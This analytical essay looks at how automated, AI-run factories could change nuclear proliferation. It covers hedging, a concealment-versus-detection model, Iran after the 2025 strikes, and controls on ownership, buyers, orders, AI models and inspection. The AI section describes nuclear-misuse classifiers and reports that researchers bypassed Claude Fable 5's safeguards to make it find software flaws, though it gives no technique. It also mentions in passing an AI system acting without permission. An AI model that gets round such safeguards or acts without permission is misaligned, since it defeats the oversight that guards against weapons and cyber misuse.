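Hymans's answer is partly that many states lack the organisation needed to build a bomb. But that does not explain why well-run states with the necessary industry have held back. In an earlier book, *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argues that few leaders want the bomb. In this view, a leader who decides to build one is unusual in both fearing an outside enemy and being confident that the nation can stand up to it.

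Abandoned programmes fit this quite well. Montgomery names Japan, Sweden and others that only explored the idea, as well as Brazil and Argentina, which went further but had no strong reason to finish. Montgomery admits that lack of motive is hard to study. A government that gave up for technical reasons might prefer to say it had never really wanted a bomb.

Research on nuclear latency suggests another reason to hedge, or stop short of building a bomb. A government that already gets bargaining power from latency has less to gain from finishing a bomb and more to lose. Following the political scientist Vipin Narang, Allison and Herzog distinguish hedging from hiding (building weapons in secret) and sprinting (building them openly as fast as possible). A hedging state might start hiding if it thought detection had become less likely, and a hiding state might sprint if it feared exposure.

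A government with general-purpose factories could hedge with almost no extra effort or expense. It would not have to build an enrichment plant to show that it could, or make any decision about weapons. That might satisfy many governments, though their neighbours would find it harder to tell which governments were hedging and which just had many factories.

Widespread lack of interest gives less protection as the number of capable states grows. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know the full fuel cycle and have not built weapons. They assume that each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret weapons programme, so:

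expected attempts per year = 10 × 0.005 = 0.05

That is one attempt every 20 years. If 50 more states became capable and were equally likely to try, there would be three attempts per decade. If those 50 states were only a fifth as likely to try, the total would still double, to one attempt per decade.

Allison and Herzog compare their rate with the historical record. Since 1991 other countries have uncovered four major secret efforts, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of these began before 1991, leaving two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. The comparison is reasonable, but it cannot include programmes that nobody has found. The calculation also treats each country's decision as independent, but one new nuclear state would give its neighbours a reason to reconsider, and capable neighbours could act quickly.

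### Montgomery's four stages

Other governments would also react to any state that tried. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they put it into production or widespread use. Integration means changing existing systems to use it. In the last stage, stabilisation, other states and institutions try to contain or reverse the effects.

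To make nuclear weapons with robotic factories, a country would have to get through four stages. It would have to buy or copy the robots (diffusion), get them making precision equipment (adoption), fit that equipment into a weapons programme with its own uranium and staff (integration), and then keep the programme going despite other governments' responses. Export controls and sabotage can interfere with diffusion, missing skills can prevent adoption, and bad management or half-hearted leaders can prevent integration. In the last stage, other governments can strengthen norms against nuclear weapons or negotiate limits.

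Montgomery looks at the net effects of a country acquiring a technology instead of the first effects, because so much can go wrong afterward. Montgomery cites Kroenig's research, which found that states transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, and considers the results of those transfers limited. Khan's network even helped those trying to stop proliferation by revealing what its customers were doing.

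Montgomery calls the result "quasi-homeostasis", the political scientist Robert Jervis's term for systems in which people's responses to one another dampen change. Disarmament has been as slow as proliferation, and South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that it truly possessed. Montgomery expects 3D printing, AI and remote sensing to have a small net effect too, partly because each helps those looking for secret programmes as well as those running them.

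The four stages show why a new machine does not necessarily lead to a new nuclear state. But they might be less reassuring about robotic industry than about the technologies Montgomery considers. Countries often failed at adoption and integration because they received equipment without people who knew how to use it, and an AI-run factory would bring some of that skill with it. It would have less effect on the motive to build weapons, and none on other governments' willingness to react, though they might take longer to notice.

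Reactions also need not balance the original change. Governments strengthened inspections after discovering Iraq's programme and tightened export controls after discovering Khan's network, but by then Iraq had been working on a weapon for years and Pakistan had the bomb. A slow reaction is good enough when the technology also spreads slowly, but an industry that doubles every year would allow much less time to recover from a mistake.

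### Concealment minus detection

Allison and Herzog build their model around this difference in speed. They use two indices, *P* for how well a state could conceal a nuclear programme and *D* for how well others could detect one:

relative advantage index = *P* − *D*

They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 in 2025, so the index starts at 20 − 50 = −30. A negative number means that detection is ahead. Commercial technology then improves concealment along a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off towards 120. Detection improves in steps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis.

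The model then converts the index into the chance that a secret programme is detected. This chance is roughly 50 per cent when the index is zero and never falls below 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog combine it with their rate of 0.05 attempts a year to calculate the number of undetected attempts over a decade.

Six scenarios combine three speeds of progress in the technologies that help concealment, doubling every three years, every 25 months or every seven months, with two levels of improvement in detection. The first level is two modest upgrades, and the second is a "moonshot" of three larger, mostly earlier ones. These scenarios hold the rate of attempts constant. In a further set, attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead of detection, because states that had held back see an opportunity. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme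 within ten years.

| Doubling time of the technology | Modest upgrades | Moonshot | Modest upgrades, opportunistic states | Moonshot, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the slowest case, better detection removes almost all the risk. In the fastest case, it makes hardly any difference unless states are opportunistic, and even then the risk stays above one half. Allison and Herzog conclude that at such speeds, restricting the technology or reducing countries' reasons for wanting a bomb would help more. They also find that when concealment improves quickly, it helps more to introduce an upgrade two years earlier than to double its size.

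The inputs are illustrative. Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure the problem, not a forecast, and nobody has measured concealment or detection on these scales. Some of the main results follow almost directly from the numbers they chose. Concealment can approach 120, while the moonshot raises detection only to 82, so concealment must overtake detection if it improves fast enough. In the slowest case, detection stays ahead partly because the simulation stops at ten years. Under the model's equations, concealment would pass detection about four months later.

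The model also almost certainly overstates how likely detection is today. At its starting point, with the index at −30, the formula gives a secret programme less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping detection, yet American intelligence took years to suspect that Kangson had a nuclear purpose. The model's percentages should therefore carry very little weight.

The assumption about steps is better supported. Allison and Herzog trace improvements in detection to the Cold War, Iraq and Khan's network, and Montgomery uses some of the same episodes to show that the system corrects itself. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether correction after the event will be fast enough next time, and the history of slower technologies cannot settle that question.

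### Iran after the bombing

Governments can also react with force, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. Iran had enrichment plants and a stock of uranium close to weapons grade, but it denied wanting a weapon and had not built one when they attacked.

The campaign seems to have stopped production at the known plants. Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025 (WGAU, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026).

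But the Arms Control Association judged that the uranium had probably survived, and the strikes did not end the dispute. On 27 February 2026 Grossi reported regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites that inspectors could not explain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The United States went to war with Iran the next day. President Trump said that a major reason was to deny Iran the ability to develop nuclear weapons, though he had insisted that the strikes of the previous June had "obliterated" its nuclear programme.

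Grossi's two statements may both be right, because people can clear rubble or move equipment without rebuilding anything. The October statement covers only the damaged facilities, so it is good evidence that Iran has not restored its old plants but much weaker evidence about what it may be doing elsewhere.

The new war has damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), so the later damage was presumably smaller.

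Inspectors have learned little in the meantime. In July 2026 the UN's political affairs chief said the IAEA had reported no verification on the ground under Iran's safeguards agreement (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). In September inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. That month, for the first time in 20 years, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance.

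In November the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the missing enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected. Iran had declared the plant the day before the bombing began. Reuters reports that diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the campaign targeted. In March Grossi had said the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the same tunnels. An enrichment plant and the material to feed it may therefore be in one place that no inspector has entered. The agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use.

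Iran told the IAEA's board that Western governments wanted immediate inspections to gather intelligence for another attack. It pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and said that countries that valued safeguards would not have bombed facilities covered by them. Iran has an interest in making this argument, and it is still legally obliged to admit inspectors. But the United States has been at war with it for nine months, so its fear of another attack is plausible. The bombing slowed the programme, but it also gave Iran a reason to keep out the inspectors who could assess how much.

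A state with a large robotic industry would be harder to disarm by force. Iran's enrichment took place at a few well-known sites, and the machines there were difficult to replace. If ordinary factories could replace them quickly, attackers would have to strike repeatedly or bomb much of the country's civilian industry. A worried rival might instead attack before the factories had multiplied, with even less evidence of intent than in Iran's case.

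Other governments could conclude from Iran's experience that approaching a bomb is dangerous. They could instead conclude that stopping just short of one is dangerous, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and has kept opening enrichment plants without anyone bombing them.

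## How could automated factories be governed?

Long before considering military strikes, governments could control who owns an automated factory, who buys its machines, what it makes, which AI runs it and what outsiders may inspect. Governments or companies have tried versions of all five controls, but mostly on things much easier to define than a factory that can make almost anything.

### Who may own a factory

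In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, considered how to put atomic energy under international control. Its technical advisers, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, rejected letting each country run its own plants under international inspection. The same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes, so inspectors would have had to judge the owner's intentions.

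The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium supplies and own every plant able to make fissile material. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Any enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know at once and would have plants on their own territory.

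The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. Soviet leaders also disliked foreigners owning and inspecting industry on their territory, and they were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan.

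In 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was its only serious rival, yet the two could not agree on who should give something up first. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to agree on rules while automated factories have few owners.

The plan would also be harder to apply to factories. Enrichment is a distinct activity that most industry can do without, but an authority that owned every factory able to make precision machinery would own much of the world's manufacturing. Private companies also lead the development of robotics. At a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants doubted that proposals modelled on the IAEA would suit AI, partly because private companies lead its development.

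Shared ownership has worked on a smaller scale. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco by treaty in 1970, and a committee of the three governments must approve any transfer of its technology. The French centrifuge plant at Tricastin uses Urenco-designed machines on "black box" terms, which give its operator working centrifuges but not the knowledge to make them. The older diffusion plant there belonged to Eurodif, whose foreign partners paid for a share of the output but never received the technology.

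These arrangements place almost no burden on ordinary industry because they cover so few plants. Their failures involved people more than machines. Khan took Urenco's plans despite the three governments' oversight. Iran bought an indirect stake in Eurodif in the 1970s, fell out with France after its 1979 revolution and never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

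Governments could still use the 1946 idea without owning ordinary factories. If they agreed that only multinational companies may enrich uranium, a national enrichment plant would be a violation even in a country where any factory could make the centrifuges. The main difficulty would be persuading countries with national plants to give them up.

### Who may buy the machines

Biology has a working system for screening customers. A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it. Many of these companies first check that the customer is a real institution with a plausible use for the order. They also compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and a specialist reviews any worrying match. In 2009 several leading companies formed a consortium with a common screening procedure, and it has estimated that its members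 have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make DNA to order.

This is little burden to customers, because most orders are plainly harmless. The main weakness is the other 20 per cent, since the system has been voluntary for most of its history. It also depends on laboratories continuing to order from companies. Laboratories can already buy small benchtop machines that make DNA, and in 2023 the American government extended its screening guidance to the manufacturers of these machines.

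A robot maker could check its customers in the same way, and would have good reasons to do so. According to the Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of a 2018 workshop on 3D printing, manufacturers want to protect their designs and reputation and avoid liability. But a check at the time of sale doesn't show where a machine goes afterwards.

Some makers of precision machine tools fit a device that detects when the machine has been moved and stops it from running until the maker has confirmed its location and unlocked it. The workshop considered a similar location-based lock for 3D printers. In a public example of remote locking, Russian troops took tractors and harvesters from a dealer in occupied Ukraine in 2022, but the dealer had them locked, and they were useless when they reached Chechnya.

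Locks that disable a machine when it is moved can inconvenience honest owners. A firm that rearranges its own workshop may have to stop production and wait for a technician. The most likely failure is that someone makes something prohibited without moving the machine, since the lock detects only movement. A lock also gives the manufacturer, and perhaps its government, the power to shut down a customer's factory. Many countries would resent that, and some would start making their own machines to avoid it.

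Controls on AI chips are the largest current attempt to restrict who can buy a general-purpose technology. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to be able to confirm their location, which would make them more like the lockable machine tools.

In April 2025 the chip designer Nvidia warned that a single tightening of the chip export controls would cost it up to $5.5 billion. The controls have also given China a strong reason to develop its own chips, much as export bans may have done for carbon fibre. If the controls slow the spread of automated factories, they will do so mostly while the world still depends on a few chipmakers.

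### The charge of entrenchment

All these controls favour companies that are already large. If a robot maker needed a compliance office costing $500,000 a year, that would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 10 per cent for one with sales of $5 million. Participants in the Stanley Center's workshop worried that smaller firms lacked the resources to keep up with the rules. They suggested that large firms could share their expertise, since companies generally cooperate on compliance even when they compete for customers. Governments could also run the checks for free.

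The same objection is harder to answer for countries. A poor country that cannot buy automated factories might stay poor while its neighbours' output doubled every year or two, a far greater loss than going without an enrichment plant. It would also have reason to see non-proliferation as an excuse, since the countries writing the rules would also be selling the factories.

The usual reply is to share the technology's benefits instead of the technology itself. Eurodif's partners were supposed to get fuel without learning how to enrich uranium, and a country with an automated factory could similarly sell cheap goods to countries without one. This works only if the buyers trust the supplier, as Iran's experience with Eurodif shows. It may be better to sell the factories freely and keep the strict conditions for the few machines, materials and AI models most directly relevant to nuclear work.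 Buyers of anything else would face little more than an identity check.

### What a factory may be asked to make

DNA synthesis companies screen the order as well as the customer, and factories could try to do the same. Software would compare the digital file for each job with a list of sensitive parts before the machines started.

Many colour copiers already have a similar safeguard, which blocks copies of banknotes. It is cheap and rarely inconveniences anyone, but it works because central banks add special marks that copiers can detect. Dangerous DNA sequences are also fairly recognisable, because they resemble those of known organisms. Machine parts are harder to recognise because they carry no such marks and the same shape may have many innocent uses. Governments had the same difficulty when they tried to write control-list entries for 3D printers.

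Order screening might nevertheless work better in an AI-run factory than it does today. A print-to-order company may see only one part and have no idea what it is for. Participants at the workshop saw these companies as a gap in the controls because one might make a controlled item without realising it. An AI that had to assemble and test a whole product, and work out why it ran hot, would need to understand what the product was supposed to do, so it would be much better placed to notice a suspicious order. The check would then depend on the AI's judgement and on its owner's willingness to let it refuse work.

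Customers would worry that screening could expose their trade secrets. An aircraft company will not want a government, or a rival that runs the screening service, to see the design of its next engine. DNA companies have the same problem. SecureDNA, a free screening system, addresses it by using cryptography to compare an order with a list of hazards without revealing either to the other side. A factory could also run the check on its own computers and report only the matches. These methods work best for exact comparisons. Software that has to judge what an unfamiliar machine is for would need access to much more of the design, and a human reviewer may too.

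A complete list of sensitive nuclear parts would itself be dangerous, so governments could not give it to every factory. They would have to provide vaguer descriptions, which would flag more innocent orders.

### Which AI runs the factory

AI developers already try to stop their models from helping with nuclear weapons. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and use separate AI systems called classifiers to detect such requests and block or report them. They also look for patterns of misuse across many conversations.

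A private company may not know which questions are dangerous, because the answers are classified. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list was written so that people without access to classified information could use it.

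Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on hundreds of invented conversations, since it could not show the government its users' real ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying conversations, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall.

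These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test conversations were worrying ones. If *h* is that share, then:

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 conversations in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, nearly every conversation is harmless. If one in 100,000 were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case it caught.

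The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on a share of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic offered its method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they don't have to use it.

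This cooperation depends on politics as well as technology. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

AI developers have generally put more effort into the risks of biological and chemical weapons than into those of nuclear weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped formally tracking nuclear and radiological risk and made it a subject for research instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives these reasons: a weapon requires fissile material and special equipment, much of the knowledge is secret, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its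 September models likewise lists evaluations for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), based on workshops with nuclear security experts, also treats access to nuclear material as the main obstacle for a malicious actor, and suggests that protecting nuclear sites may do more good than restricting what models can do. That is sensible while the material exists only at guarded sites and few people could make more, but it would be much less so if an AI could run factories that made the equipment for producing it. The safeguards developers have described mainly concern what a model tells people, and a model that operates machinery would need safeguards on what it does.

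Governments could test for this before a model's release. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will run the evaluations in classified environments, which removes the obstacle OpenAI describes. A test for factory AI might check whether a model controlling machine tools declines work that government experts recognise as nuclear.

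Developers could also offer different versions of a model to different customers. Anthropic sells a general version of its September model, Claude Fable 5.1, and reserves a less restricted one, Mythos 5.1, for people and organisations it has vetted. Developers of factory models could similarly reserve a version that accepts nuclear work for licensed nuclear manufacturers.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

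In June 2026 the United States tried a much blunter control on AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few partners. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model anywhere in the world.

The reason was cybersecurity, not nuclear weapons. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Cyber Security News reports that the Commerce Department relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule against exports for military intelligence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

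Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It supports a legal power to block unsafe models but wanted a clear, fair process based on technical facts.

The government lifted the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about failed safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are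 back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

The episode shows that a government can shut off a model within hours if it runs on a company's own computers. No export control on machine tools has ever worked that fast, because export controls can't recall tools that have already left the country. If foreign factories depended on a model running on an American company's computers, the United States could stop them all at once.

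That would also be the main drawback. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so most users could switch to those. Switching might be harder for a factory that had spent months adapting one model to its machines. Manufacturers who feared a sudden shutdown order would want a model that nobody could switch off, and governments would want one for their whole country.

Anthropic tested several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order removed one source of an ability still available from a Chinese company. A control on factory AI would have the same problem as soon as a second country had a good enough model, and no order can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

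Officials and developers also had no agreed way to judge how serious the failure was. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting one. It rates a safeguard failure by how much it adds to what people can already do, how many tasks it affects, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would matter most for factories, because there is little point in shutting down a model over something an ordinary workshop can make.

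### What outsiders may inspect

Countries could also agree to declare their large automated factories and let international inspectors visit them. The nearest precedent in ordinary industry is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants that make only legal products but could make illegal ones. American chemical companies helped negotiate the inspection rules and supported the treaty, partly because the rules protect their trade secrets. A company can cover equipment or limit where inspectors go if it shows in another way that it is complying.

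Inspections still take staff time, and inspectors in a country with many factories would need some way to choose which ones to visit, because random visits would achieve little. If they visited 1,000 out of 100,000 factories at random each year, a hidden workshop would have a 1 per cent chance of a visit in any year and about a 5 per cent chance over five years.

Automation could make a factory easier to inspect. Participants in the Stanley Center's workshop discussed keeping one continuous digital record of each product, from design to use. Manufacturers would want such a record anyway to trace defects. Inspectors could compare it with the materials the factory bought and the goods it sold, much as the IAEA compares operating records with nuclear material. Inspectors would still need to see the factory, because records alone would not be enough if the government were breaking the rules.

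The most likely failure is that a government keeps inspectors out or leaves a site off its declaration. Chemical weapons inspectors spent years questioning gaps in Syria's declaration after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing.

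### One uncooperative state

These controls differ most in whom they could restrain. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the ownership row covers enrichment plants only.

| Control | Cost to ordinary industry | Effect on a private firm | Effect on a state that imports machines or AI | Effect on a self-sufficient state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Very low | Strong | Depends on a treaty | Depends on a treaty |
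| Buyers | Moderate | Strong | Strong at first, then fading | Almost none |
| Orders | Moderate to high | Strong if the law requires it | Weak unless foreign suppliers run the check | Almost none |
| AI model | Low until a shutdown | Strong if the developer hosts the model | Strong while the model runs abroad | Almost none |
| Inspection | Moderate | Strong | Depends on consent | Depends on consent |

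Private firms are the easiest to control because governments have authority over them. Self-sufficient states are the hardest, but most of those could have made nuclear weapons long ago. The controls would matter most for states that still depended on foreign suppliers, though one willing supplier might be enough.

The arithmetic supports the critics. If ten countries could supply automated factories and each had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a suspicious buyer, the chance that all ten would refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With 30 suppliers, that chance falls to about 4 per cent.

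In practice, suppliers don't decide independently. They share information about refusals, press one another to hold back and have their own reasons not to want another nuclear state. A buyer with only one possible supplier is also easier to watch and has to accept that supplier's terms, so controls can still gain time and information even if one supplier is willing to sell. But the calculation is a strong argument for acting while there are few suppliers, since each new one makes it less likely that all of them will refuse.

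### Policies aimed at motives

Controls on factories are meant to reduce the number of states that could make a bomb, but governments can also try to reduce the number that want one. In Allison and Herzog's calculation, halving the number of capable states would reduce the expected number of attempts as much as halving the chance that each one tries. But controls on machines lose their effect as countries learn to make their own, whereas a country that feels safe without a bomb has no more reason to build one after its factories improve.

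Alliances have the best record of keeping countries from building nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear weapons work, and both depended too much on its protection to refuse. Guaranteed fuel supplies give countries one less reason to enrich uranium themselves. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons.

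Neither policy burdens ordinary manufacturers, but an alliance commits the protector to fight for another country, and it works only while that country believes the promise. Weaker promises can do harm when they fail. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, so other governments have reason to doubt such assurances.

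Such policies also do nothing about a company that sells to whoever pays, or an AI system that acts without permission. Those cases need controls on buyers, orders and models, where the law can reach the owner. For a state that can already build everything itself, alliances and fuel guarantees may be the only peaceful policies that still work without its consent to inspection. They are also slow, because a government that has doubted its allies for decades will not start trusting them in the year or two it might take to build a plant.
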